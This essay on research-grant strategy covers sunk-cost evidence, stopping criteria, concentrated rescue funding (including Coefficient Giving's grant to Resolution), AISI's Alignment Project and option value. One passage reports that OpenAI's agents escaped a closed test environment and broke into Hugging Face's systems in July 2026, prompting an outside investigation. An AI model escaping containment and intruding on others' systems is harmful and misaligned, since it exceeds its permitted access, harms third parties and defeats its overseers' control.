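Armstrong and colleagues also tried Staw's case with advertising or product design in place of research. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, the original choice received on average 54% of the new money after bad results and 55% after good ones. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave Staw's original story, in Polish, to another 365 people. They put more money into successful projects, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw's study, this one did not ask participants responsible for the first choice to write a short justification of it. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

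The wider literature gives more support to the sunk-cost effect. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 measurements from research between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that sunk costs influence people. The size of the effect differed between decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. Renewing a grant is the second kind of decision, so the theatre experiment is a poor guide to it. Training in economics did not reduce the effect. Older people were less prone to it, which matters because many of the experiments used students.

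People persist with failing projects for other reasons too. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on such persistence, which had produced many competing explanations. One is the wish to finish whatever is nearly complete. Some researchers think experimenters have often mistaken this wish for an effect of sunk costs.

Newer studies with real stakes have found effects of very different sizes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues charged 1,806 people $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a paid counting task. Everyone knew the possible prices beforehand, so no one could take a high price as a sign of a better task. People who paid $2 more kept going only about a minute longer, in a task that lasted 14 minutes on average. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell's *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could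 then swap it for one that was better in every respect, yet 23% kept the worse one. About a third of that effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

Evidence from companies bears more closely on a funder's decisions. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* reports a study of public companies' acquisitions in which Guenzel found that sunk costs affected whether the companies later sold what they had bought.

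The effect is probably real but uneven and often small, and it may not be a single bias. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) gave 395 people several of the standard stories and found that their answers to one story did little to predict their answers to the next. A foundation can't expect to hire people who are immune to the effect, and it shouldn't assume that a sunk-cost error explains every long-running grant.

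### Stopping too early

Some people stop too early. Chip Heath argued in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) that people set mental budgets and track their spending against them. Once they have used up the budget for a purpose, they tend to refuse to spend more, even when further spending would bring in more than it costs. On this account, people overspend mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track what they have spent.

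Research grants have explicit budgets, which makes it easy to stop a project too early because of what it has already spent. Suppose a team has spent its $3 million and asks for $200,000 to finish analysing its last experiment. A funder may refuse because the team has already spent its budget. But the $3 million is irrelevant to this request, just as it would be if the team cited it as a reason to continue. The funder should compare the finished analysis with what else $200,000 would buy.

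Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people made both mistakes. The participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect when they answered questions about imaginary cases, but when they made actual choices, a higher initial cost made them less committed.

Becoming less willing to invest after heavy spending is not always an error. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely cite a survey in which petroleum geologists, asked whether to continue an exploration project, showed the reverse of the usual sunk cost effect. Each dry well is evidence that the next will be dry too, so a geologist who gives up after several may be updating correctly. Failed experiments give a research funder the same kind of evidence, but the fact that a budget has run out does not.

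Funders are more likely to discover that they stopped too late than that they stopped too early. When a foundation funds an agenda for too long, poor results accumulate and somebody eventually notices. But it seldom finds out what an agenda it dropped too soon would have produced, unless another funder takes over. A grantmaker who learns only from experience will therefore tend to become too quick to stop.

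### Can honouring sunk costs be rational?

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people often have good reasons to take past spending into account. These reasons involve information, reputation, and limits of money and time, and each applies to research funders in some cases.

Past spending can be useful evidence about a project when better evidence is missing. Baliga and Ely argue that people who have forgotten why they began a project can take a large investment as a sign that it once looked promising. In their experiment, participants with limited memory showed the usual sunk-cost effect, while the others showed the reverse. Foundations can lose this knowledge too when staff leave. A new grantmaker who inherits a $5 million grant with no notes might reasonably assume that a predecessor saw something in it. But most foundations keep the original proposal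 and later reports, which are much better evidence than the size of the grant. Past spending may also have brought success closer, as when a team has built most of a dataset, though ten years of failed attempts at a proof may have made no progress.

A funder's reputation matters because researchers leave other jobs, move cities and take on students in the expectation of its money. If a foundation often drops agendas at the first disappointment, good people will avoid its riskier projects, and it should count that future loss. This is a reason to keep promises and give fair notice, but not to renew a failing agenda indefinitely. If a funder were known never to stop, applicants would learn that a first grant was enough to keep them funded.

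Limited money can also be a good reason to finish an existing agenda. Suppose a small foundation has $2 million left, which is enough to finish its current agenda. It can't afford to start a better one that needs $5 million unless it finds a partner. This reason hardly applies to a funder as large as Coefficient. Time is a more serious limit for a large funder. If it expects AI to transform the world within three years, an agenda one year from a useful result may be a better choice than a more promising one that would need four.

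In all these cases the funder is responding to a lasting effect of past spending, such as evidence, expectations or a smaller budget. It would do better to estimate these effects directly than to adopt a general rule of honouring sunk costs.

### How ARPA-E changes projects midway

Most public funders largely leave researchers alone after awarding a grant. By contrast, programme directors at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy agency that funds high-risk energy research, can lengthen or shorten a project, change its budget, or end it. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

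Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, drew on the agency's internal data to study how its staff used these powers. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects they had shortened or cut were less likely to yield research outputs in the short term than other projects of about the same final size.

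This pattern would appear whether the staff had correctly picked out weaker projects or the cuts themselves had disrupted the work. A count of short-term outputs also can't show whether a project would have produced useful results ten years later, so the study gives more support for stopping applied work early than for stopping slow theory early.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive when the funder also accepts high risk at the start. For example, ten risky projects at $4 million each would cost $40 million. If staff could recognise six failures and stop them after spending $1 million on each, the total would fall to $22 million, and the other $18 million could pay for four more risky projects.

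ARPA-E's staffing may make it easier to decide whether to stop a project. Gerbi (2023), in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, writes that ARPA staff serve limited terms, so they don't compete with each other for promotion and can discuss risks frankly. With turnover, the person who reviews a project also may not be the one who chose it. But Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits research with a defined mission, on technologies at an early stage of improvement. Experiments with sparse autoencoders or debate fit that description better than agent foundations does.

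### Pressures on the grantmaker

A grantmaker who recommended an agenda may look foolish if it ends, and other people often reward persistence. Umphres (2020) ran experiments with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers who chose to invest more as more competent, warm and confident if they had already invested than if they had not. If donors and board members react the same way, continuing a bad grant can help a grantmaker's career while harming the foundation's work. The finance scholar Ilya Strebulaev describes a similar incentive in financial institutions, which may delay admitting large losses to protect their reputations.

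Personal ties also make it harder to stop funding an agenda. Few people work on AI safety, so a grantmaker will often know the researchers whose salaries depend on the decision, and may have worked with them. These ties also give the grantmaker information, since researchers tell people they trust about problems they would leave out of a report. But researchers may say less if they think they could lose their jobs for being candid.

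Grantmakers may also fear that ending one grant will damage a small field. This isn't a sunk-cost error, because the damage would lie in the future. The risk can be real when one funder supplies most of the money, and other donors might take its exit as a judgment on the field and leave too. But if every funder keeps paying to protect the field, researchers may go on for years without learning that informed people have lost confidence in their agenda.

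Some pressures push funders to stop early. Coefficient's staff have lately preferred to start new organisations, and a founder with a fresh idea is more exciting than a team explaining a third year of difficulty. A foundation that guards only against sunk costs could make this bias towards new projects worse.

### Three remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is to ask whether one would fund the agenda today as a new proposal, taking what it has already built as given. In the example at the start of this section, an agenda had used $8 million and needed $2 million more. The funder should imagine strangers who already have the software, staff and results and are asking for $2 million. If the funder imagined starting from nothing, the proposal would cost $10 million and fail the test. Even when the question is put correctly, the answer depends on the estimated chance of success,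 which past investment may have inflated. The funder in that example should continue only if the chance is above 20%. If the true chance were 15%, overestimating it by seven percentage points, the gap Arkes and Blumer found between their two groups, would be enough to reverse the decision.

Another remedy is to have someone who did not make the original grant decide whether to renew it. Staw's results favour this, although Białek and colleagues found that responsibility made no difference. Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support, and a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results. A new reviewer may also be prone to the sunk-cost error. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments with 6,076 people, which found that people also honour someone else's sunk costs. In AI safety, the larger difficulty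 is finding a reviewer who understands the agenda, since a funder may have only one specialist in it. A new reviewer may also want to look tougher than the last one.

A funder can also write stopping criteria when it makes the grant, before it has spent anything or formed ties with the team. The criteria should name a result, a deadline and what will happen if the grantee misses it. For work on sparse autoencoders, one criterion might be that they beat simpler methods within 18 months at a task their supporters have chosen. Written criteria make it harder to excuse a failure afterwards, and they spare the grantee an unexplained refusal. But they are only as good as the test they name, and even specialists may disagree about whether a sound agenda should have passed it, as the dispute over DeepMind's probing study showed.

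Fixed criteria are most dangerous for slow theoretical work. If viable agendas have a 5% chance of a decisive result each year, as in the slower of the two earlier examples, a rule that ends every agenda after three years without one will wrongly end 86% of viable agendas. The foundation would have to wait about 31 years to reduce that to 20%.

For agent foundations, a funder might therefore look for smaller steps, such as stating a problem precisely enough for outside mathematicians to work on it, proving a special case, or showing that a promising idea fails. Even these criteria can mislead, because a group can prove many small theorems without getting closer to its goal. The funder could also review the agenda after a missed criterion instead of ending funding automatically, but this gives supporters another chance to explain the failure away. As a compromise, the funder could allow a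 single extension, and only if the group makes a new written prediction.

A foundation may still reasonably cap its spending on a slow agenda, even a sound one, to keep money for other work. When it reaches the cap, it should tell the researchers and other funders that this is why it stopped, so that a more patient donor does not think the foundation judged the agenda a failure.

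## The case for concentrated rescue funding

A funder who has put past spending aside may still conclude that a stalled agenda needs money, and far more of it than before. The argument for such a rescue has five premises:

- An agenda's output rises steeply with its budget until it reaches a certain size.
- The stalled agenda is below that size.
- It is starved and not refuted.
- Its leaders can turn money into good staff.
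- No other use of the money would do more good.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If a funder gives each premise an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

### When to concentrate and when to split

Small research teams can be inefficient. For example, two people may be unable to run an experiment that needs a theorist, an engineer and someone to manage the computing. In an invented formula for this effect, an agenda with a budget of x million dollars a year might produce x² / (x² + 9) units of output, which approaches but never reaches 1 as the budget grows.

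| Yearly budget | Output | Added by the last $1M |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $2M | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| $3M | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| $4M | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| $5M | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| $6M | 0.80 | 0.06 |

The second and third million each add about twice as much output as the first, and each later million adds less than the one before. Output per dollar is highest at $3M, so that can serve as the threshold.

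A funder with $3M a year to spend on two identical agendas that have no other income should give it all to one. That yields 0.5, while giving each $1.5M yields 0.2 apiece, or 0.4 in all. With $6M, the funder should split the money, because two agendas with $3M each yield 1.0 in all, while one with $6M yields 0.8. The two choices are equal at about $4.2M, where each yields 0.67. Concentration is therefore right only when money is short relative to the threshold.

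A foundation that spends $1 billion a year on AI safety can afford $3M, so on these numbers it should fund both agendas up to the threshold. It would have to choose between them only if the threshold were very high or if something other than money were scarce, as researchers often are. If both agendas would hire from the same dozen qualified people, the same arithmetic applies to staff, and even a very rich funder may do better to build one good team than two weak ones.

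The case for concentration depends on the steep part of the curve, which may not exist. If output were x / (x + 3), an agenda with $3M would still produce 0.5, but two with $1.5M each would together produce 0.67, and splitting the money would produce more at every budget. A funder who has seen only one well-funded team can't tell which curve is right. The steep part is most doubtful in theoretical research, where one salaried mathematician can sometimes make progress alone.

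Even if there is a threshold, nobody knows where it is. Changing the 9 in the first formula to 100 moves the threshold from $3M to $10M, and a $3M rescue then produces only 0.08. Supporters could say afterwards that the grant was too small, and they might be right, but they could say the same after a $10M or $30M grant. Funders should therefore set stopping criteria for a rescue that specify both the size the team must reach and the result it must produce.

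### How likely the agenda must be to work

A rescue produces nothing if the agenda isn't viable. Suppose a $3M rescue has an expected value of 0.5 if the agenda is viable, and the same money would certainly produce a value of 0.2 elsewhere. The rescue is then the better use of the money only if the chance that the agenda is viable exceeds 40%.

In the earlier updating example, three quiet years lowered the estimate to 34% for an agenda with a 20% yearly chance of a decisive result. Rescuing that agenda is worth 0.17, so the funder should decline. For an agenda with a 5% yearly chance, the estimate fell only to 46%, and a rescue is worth 0.23.

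But an agenda with a 5% chance of a decisive result each year takes 20 years on average to produce one, compared with five years at 20%. If there is more than about a 13% chance that the work will come too late to matter, its value drops below 0.2 and the rescue is no longer worthwhile. Funders with short timelines would put that chance far higher.

If an agenda slowed because it lacked staff, a rescue might restore its earlier pace. An underfunded agenda is therefore a good candidate for rescue, since its poor record is weak evidence against it and more money would speed it up.

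Supporters of a refuted agenda will usually say that it is starved of funding too, and most will believe it. In the example, the line is at 40%, between estimates of 34% and 46%, and the disagreements that Baig and colleagues found suggest that no grantmaker can judge an agenda's prospects that precisely. A calculation like this can rule out agendas far below the line, but for those near it, a funder needs new evidence more than a better calculation.

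### The Resolution grant

A recent example of concentrated funding is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligent AI. Its founders launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent and announced the grant in July. Coefficient's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

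According to Resolution's announcement, Coefficient gave a base of $108 million and made another $52 million conditional on hiring success and compute needs. The base includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to outside researchers and to infrastructure the field shares. Coefficient is the only funder for now. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

The grant paid to start a new organisation rather than save a failing one, and Resolution's results are not yet known. So it is a good example of how a funder can act on the argument for scale, but not yet evidence that the argument is right.

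Resolution set out that argument at its launch. AI companies mostly watch how their models behave and fix what goes wrong. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training and testing will also behave well on long real-world tasks where people can't check it closely. One such reason would be a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Theorists have proofs like this for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove such results under stated assumptions about training, and then to make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can.

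Its founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, but they expect partial successes in different areas to fill each other's gaps. For example, a theorist might prove that honest argument is the best strategy in debate, but the proof is of little use if training never leads the models to that strategy. Research on how networks learn might show whether training does lead them there. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have six exchanges, while people in the same building could have hundreds.

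This is a reasonable case for frequent contact, but a weaker one for a merger. The founders' main example is their own earlier collaboration, when some of them worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and others at Timaeus, a small theory group. The two organisations evidently worked well together while separate.

Fixed costs are a better reason to expect a threshold. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who lack good security, and a group of five would need much the same protection as a group of fifty. A small group would also need much the same engineering work to build tools that every team can use. Resolution also argues that one large organisation is easier for funders to support. That helps a foundation with too few grantmakers, but it doesn't improve the research.

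Large, steady funding may also pay for expertise before it is urgently needed, as with Coefficient's earlier grant to Redwood Research. Stan reports that Redwood received $36.6 million in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in outside investigators, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on site at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But three people did the on-site work, so the episode is weak evidence that research needs large organisations.

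### Many agendas under one roof

Coefficient concentrated its money in one organisation, which will spread it across several agendas. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, the organisation's chief scientist and a co-inventor of debate, listed six initial areas: learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy, the personas that models adopt, and scalable oversight (methods, such as debate, for supervising AI that is stronger than its overseers). An even split of the base grant would be $18 million per area, but Irving doesn't plan to divide it evenly and thinks a few people can be enough for some areas.

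Asked whether Resolution might one day put everything into its best prospect, Irving gave three reasons against it. Returns on computing usually diminish strongly, so the last dollar spent on a favourite would often do more elsewhere. People will probably still disagree about how near superintelligence is when someone is about to build it, so there will be no clear moment to switch. And researchers who fear being dropped suddenly will find it hard to work well. All three reasons also apply to a foundation considering moving all its money to one agenda.

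Agent foundations is the closest thing to a rescue within the grant. Its researchers had lost their place at MIRI, and Resolution has now taken in a team of five to continue in the same spirit. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that efforts to delay it are generally a higher priority. He is unsure how much AI will speed up the team's research but thinks it worth trying. Given these views, the agenda would struggle to win a $3M rescue from a funder with short timelines. But within a larger organisation it can share the cost of tools and security, so it needs less money of its own to reach a workable size.

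This arrangement also lets a foundation without a specialist in agent foundations leave the choice to people who know the subject. Resolution gives its research directors wide freedom over their areas and has said that its final set of areas depends on which directors join. But the directors may be too sympathetic to theory in general, since they have all staked their careers on it.

### What automation could change

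Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI to help with the research. Irving thinks theory suits automation because AI systems learn and work best where their answers can be checked, as proofs can. The launch document cited an AI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Researchers would choose the definitions and decide how to model a problem, and AI systems would propose conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments.

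A correct proof about a simplified model can mislead people about a real one, so Resolution calls for experiments as a second check. Much of the work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and building tools that let one company's model check the output of another's.

Automation could move the threshold in either direction. If a handful of theorists with good AI can do what once took fifty people, small groups will need only a modest computing budget, not a rescue. But if the best results come from running thousands of AI researchers at once, only a few organisations will be able to afford them. Resolution is planning for large budgets. It originally sought $100–150 million and has said it wants to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that many lines of automated research work in parallel.

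Its leaders also doubt that automation will succeed in time. Researchers take years to develop the judgement to choose which theorems are worth proving, and at the launch the leaders thought AI had less of it than the best people. Mistakes in this judgement are hard to catch. Irving added that developers notice when they have made a weak model and can try again, but they may discover an alignment failure only after a very powerful model has acted on it.

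### Sixty projects instead of one organisation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose to spread its money across many projects. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. The total had reached £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the UK government announced the first awards. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty received grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

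Many of the recipients were new to the field. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying incentive theory to controlling AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make training outcomes more predictable. AISI therefore used its money partly to bring new people into AI safety, while Resolution mainly wants experienced researchers.

OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of the total, argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside work matters most if today's leading methods fail as AI advances, since the field would then need ideas that don't depend on them. Spreading money works well for this purpose when projects fail for different reasons. If 60 independent projects each had a 5% chance of an important result, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. But the projects could all fail if they relied on the same false assumption.

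Under the threshold formula, grants this small can add a lot to work that already has other support, but they add little on their own. They averaged £450,000, or about $600,000, and the whole fund was worth about $36 million. If 60 agendas had only those grants for a year, they would produce 2.3 units in total, while 12 agendas with $3M each would produce 6. But a professor usually has a salary, students and a laboratory already. If each project joined an effort that had $2.4M a year from other sources, the extra $600,000 would raise that effort's output from 0.39 to 0.50, and together the 60 grants would add 6.6. An underfunded agenda usually lacks such a base, so a funder who offers it $600,000 may get very little.

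The Alignment Project also makes the last premise of the rescue argument easier to test, because it shows what else the money could have funded. AISI turned down 41 of its shortlisted proposals. Funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about $25 million, less than a sixth of Resolution's grant. The reviewers presumably thought those proposals weaker, but a shortage of money was also part of the reason, since OpenAI wrote that its money let AISI fund more projects that had already passed review. Coefficient could have afforded both Resolution's grant and these proposals. A smaller foundation would have to choose, and should compare the agenda with specific proposals like these before paying for a rescue.

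A weakness of spreading money across small grants is that someone has to organise another round when they end. The government planned a second round for the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes. Sixty teams with promising first results may need new funders at about the same time.

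### Recipients who expect a rescue

The economist János Kornai introduced the idea of a soft budget constraint to explain why shortages were so widespread under socialism. When the state covers a firm's losses year after year, the firm's managers have little reason to control costs. *Soft Budget Constraint* (Roland, 2018) reports that economists now mostly treat this as a problem of incentives over time, in which an investor wants to commit to refusing a bailout but ends up paying for one. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) groups it with other economic problems that arise because people can't bind themselves in advance.

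The problem can arise even when a funder makes no error about sunk costs. An agenda might need $3M now and $2M more in two years to finish work worth $4M. Only its leaders know about the later $2M. A fully informed funder would refuse at the start, because the work costs $5M in total. Once the $3M is spent, however, another $2M would produce work worth $4M, so the funder should pay. Leaders who foresee this can ask for $3M at first and request the rest later. The funder then loses $1M overall, even though each decision was sensible given what it knew at the time.

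A soft budget constraint arises when people come to rely on rescues, so one rescue alone doesn't create it. Leaders who expect a rescue have less reason to find other donors, keep a reserve or close their weakest projects. Careful leaders may then see a careless rival receive the larger grant. Large teams are also harder to refuse, since a foundation that would let a team of five close may hesitate to put 60 people out of work.

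Resolution plans to raise much more money if it succeeds, which is the opposite of a bailout. A mixed record would be harder to judge. Resolution counts proofs that alignment is difficult as valuable results. This is good scientific practice and could warn the world of a real danger, but it also means Resolution can use either good or bad news to support a request for more money. Written stopping criteria for each research area would reduce this problem.

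### One funder and a small pool of researchers

A concentrated grant also depends heavily on one funder's judgement. If ten foundations each consider a small proposal, an agenda that one misunderstands can still get support from the others. When one foundation gives $160 million, others may reasonably decide that the area has enough money, and any mistake the foundation made in choosing people or problems can then go uncorrected for years.

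Coefficient Giving has also chosen to move fast. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if little time remains, but it leaves less time for someone to raise a good objection. Resolution's budget for outside grants offers only partial protection, since its own leaders will choose the recipients. A second large donor with its own advisers would be a better check, and Resolution says it wants a mixture of funders later.

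Staff are the other constraint. At its launch, Resolution aimed for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later job notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a figure of more than 60 in six months and offers operations staff $198,000 a year. Sixty people at that salary would cost about $12 million a year. The base grant would cover that for nine years, so a lack of money for salaries will not hold Resolution back.

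Experienced researchers are much harder to find. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting people whom other new organisations need as founders. It also said at its launch that it did not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and that this might reduce their opportunities. However, its agent foundations team now intends to take on junior researchers later.

Hiring from a healthy agenda can leave the field worse off. In the invented example, an agenda with $3M produces 0.5. If staff who account for $1M of that budget leave to start a new agenda from nothing, the old agenda's output falls to 0.31 and the new one produces only 0.10. The loss would be smaller if they left a very large team. Irving thinks the AI companies have so many safety researchers that another one adds less there than in government or at a nonprofit. But Resolution pays well above what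 nonprofits and universities usually offer and doesn't match the shares that AI companies give their staff, so it may find it easier to recruit from the places where losing people does the most harm.

### Paying in stages

Funders can reduce several of these risks with staged grants, in which they promise part of the money at first and release the rest only if the recipient meets a condition.

For the agenda discussed earlier, which has a 34% chance of being viable, an immediate rescue is worth 0.17 and spending the $3M elsewhere is worth 0.2. The funder could first spend $300,000, which would be worth 0.02 elsewhere, on a test that a viable agenda would pass 80% of the time and an unviable one 20%. The agenda will pass about 40% of the time, and a pass raises its chance of being viable to 67% and the value of the rescue to 0.34. If it fails the test, the funder spends the $3M elsewhere and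 gets 0.2. On average, the staged plan is worth 0.235 after the cost of the test, more than either an immediate rescue or a refusal.

The staged plan works only if a small sum can pay for an informative test, and the threshold argument gives a reason to doubt that. If an agenda needs $3M a year to function, a viable one may do badly with $300,000. Suppose a viable agenda would pass the test only 30% of the time, and an unviable one 20%. The staged plan is then worth 0.184, and the funder should skip the test.

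For such an agenda, the first stage should be short but fully funded. A funder with $3M could pay for three years at $1M each, which would produce 0.3 results in all, or for one year at $3M, which would produce 0.5 and show what the agenda can do at full size. The second plan is riskier for staff, and it can't reveal much about work that produces results once in 20 years. But if a team says it is too small to succeed, one year at the size it asked for is a fairer test than three more years of tight funding.

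The choice of condition also matters. Coefficient tied the last $52 million of Resolution's grant to hiring and computing. If Resolution can't find suitable people, Coefficient can use the money elsewhere, so the condition protects it well against failed hiring. The condition protects much less against a research programme that doesn't work, since an organisation can hire 60 excellent people to pursue a false idea. A hiring condition could even push leaders to recruit too fast. A funder worried about drawing staff from healthier agendas could count only recruits from outside AI safety, or from AI companies with large safety teams.

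Coefficient Giving also funds new founders in stages. Under Project Tailwind, it provides early funding and lets founders whose work is going well ask for more before the first grant runs out. This suits a new team that can show quick progress. A stalled agenda needs an equally clear rule for when work is going badly, because its supporters have already been through disappointing years and may see another as more of the same.

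Paying in stages enforces a budget only if the funder is willing to refuse the next payment. In the example of the $5M agenda, splitting the money into $3M and $2M made the bailout tempting. A written limit on total funding helps, especially if the funder publishes it, because breaking it would then invite every other recipient to ask for the same treatment. Requiring another donor to pay half of any later stage also helps, since that donor has no earlier grant to defend.

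Strict conditions on rescue funding make it harder to recruit. Someone with a permanent post may not give it up for a job that depends on a review in 12 months, and the best researchers have the most alternatives. The funder can address this by guaranteeing staff several months' pay whatever the outcome of the review, without committing to fund the agenda after it.

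## The option value of a dormant agenda

A funder who decides against rescuing an agenda may still hesitate to end it for good, because later evidence could make it attractive again. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping that choice open. Maintenance funding keeps it open, and the funder has to judge whether the option value justifies the yearly cost.

### Waiting to learn

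The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year examined irreversible decisions. A government might build on wild land now, or leave it alone and decide in a few years, when it knows more about what the land is worth. If it builds, it can't get the wilderness back. Leaving the land alone lets the government use what it learns.

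The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to undo and the decision-maker will learn something by waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation for two periods, and it carries over easily to research. Suppose that reviving an agenda would cost $3M. There is a 20% chance that next year's research elsewhere will show a revival to be worth $10M, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. A funder who works only with the average puts the value at $2M, sees that this is less than $3M, and concludes that the agenda isn't worth keeping. A funder who waits will pay the $3M only if the news is good, and so has a 20% chance of gaining $7M, which is worth $1.4M. In general, if V is the value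 of a revival and C its cost,

option value = E[max(V − C, 0)] − max(E[V] − C, 0),

where E stands for the average over what the funder might learn. Here it is $1.4M − 0. It can never be negative, because a funder who learns something can always ignore it, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had worked with the averages.

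Fisher also proved that this is the same quantity Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had analysed in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) for a firm that can put off building a factory. Postponing a decision is valuable only if the firm will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. A dormant agenda in an area where nobody else is working may therefore have almost no option value, since waiting is unlikely to bring new information.

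Rescuing a stalled agenda and winding it down are both hard to undo, because a rescue spends money the funder can't recover and winding down breaks up a team that may be hard to reassemble. Maintenance funding postpones both decisions. Arguments from option value therefore nearly always favour it, so the funder has to look closely at what it costs.

### Why it can be right to change nothing

Dixit and Pindyck also considered firms that can mothball a plant or a ship, restart it later, or scrap it. Because every switch costs money, a firm should wait to close a plant until prices have fallen well below its running costs, and wait to reopen it until they have risen well above them. Between those two prices, the best policy is to leave the plant as it is. The right decision therefore depends on whether the plant is already open, an effect economists call hysteresis.

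The same holds for an agenda that costs $3M a year to run, $0.2M a year to keep dormant and $1M to restart. If its funder expects one bad year, a pause saves $2.8M and then costs $1M to reverse, a net saving of $1.8M. The funder should pause only if the year's work is worth less than that. For another funder whose identical agenda is already dormant, restarting it for one good year would cost $3M plus the $1M restart, less the $0.2M of upkeep, or $3.8M. If a year's work is worth $2.5M, both funders should leave their agendas as they are.

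The range is narrower when conditions last longer, because the restart cost is spread over more years. If both funders expect the change to last five years, the range runs only from $2.6M to $3.0M. Uncertainty widens it again, since a funder who has just paid to switch may have to pay to switch back.

A funder who spends $3M a year on work worth $2.5M may be avoiding the future cost of restarting it, rather than committing the sunk-cost fallacy. This justification holds only if the funder really expects the work to be worth more soon. Otherwise, the funder loses $500,000 a year to avoid a restart cost it would never have to pay.

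The choice is less obvious when permanent closure is also an option. In *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, Guerra, Kort and colleagues analysed a firm that can either mothball its operation or abandon it for good. When the price is just above the level at which the firm would give up, a fall may lead it to exit and a rise may lead it to mothball. A likely reason is that upkeep is worth paying for only if recovery is probable enough, and a small rise in the price can make it so. A mildly encouraging result could likewise justify moving an agenda from reluctant yearly renewals to paid dormancy, without justifying a larger budget. Guerra and colleagues also found cases in which mothballing is not viable.

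### A rule for maintenance

Suppose a dormant agenda costs $0.2M a year to maintain. If something makes it attractive again, the funder can restart it for $1M. Had the funder scrapped it, a new team would have to rebuild it for $4M. Maintenance therefore saves $3M if a revival comes, and it pays when

yearly chance of revival × restart cost saved > yearly upkeep.

At a 10% chance, a year's upkeep costs $0.2M and has an expected value of $0.3M, so the funder should maintain the agenda. At 5%, the expected value is only $0.15M, so the funder should scrap it. Upkeep breaks even at about 6.7%.

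The same rule works over many years if the figures stay constant. If the chance of a revival is 10% a year, the funder will make ten payments on average before one happens, spending $2M to save $3M. At 5%, it will make twenty on average, spending $4M to save the same $3M.

All this assumes that a revival would be worth at least $4M, enough that the funder would rebuild the agenda even after scrapping it. If a revival were worth only $2.5M, nobody would rebuild a scrapped agenda, so maintaining it would preserve a possible gain of $1.5M after the $1M restart cost. A 10% chance of that gain is worth less than the upkeep.

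If others could rebuild a dormant agenda in time, the value of reviving it makes no difference to the rule once that value exceeds $4M. The agenda's importance is then a reason to pay the $4M when the agenda is needed. If nobody could rebuild it because the people who understood it had gone, scrapping it would lose the entire value of the revival. Even a 5% chance of a revival worth $20M would then justify upkeep of up to $0.95M a year. Supporters who want maintenance funding should therefore focus less on showing how important the agenda is and more on showing that it would be hard to rebuild.

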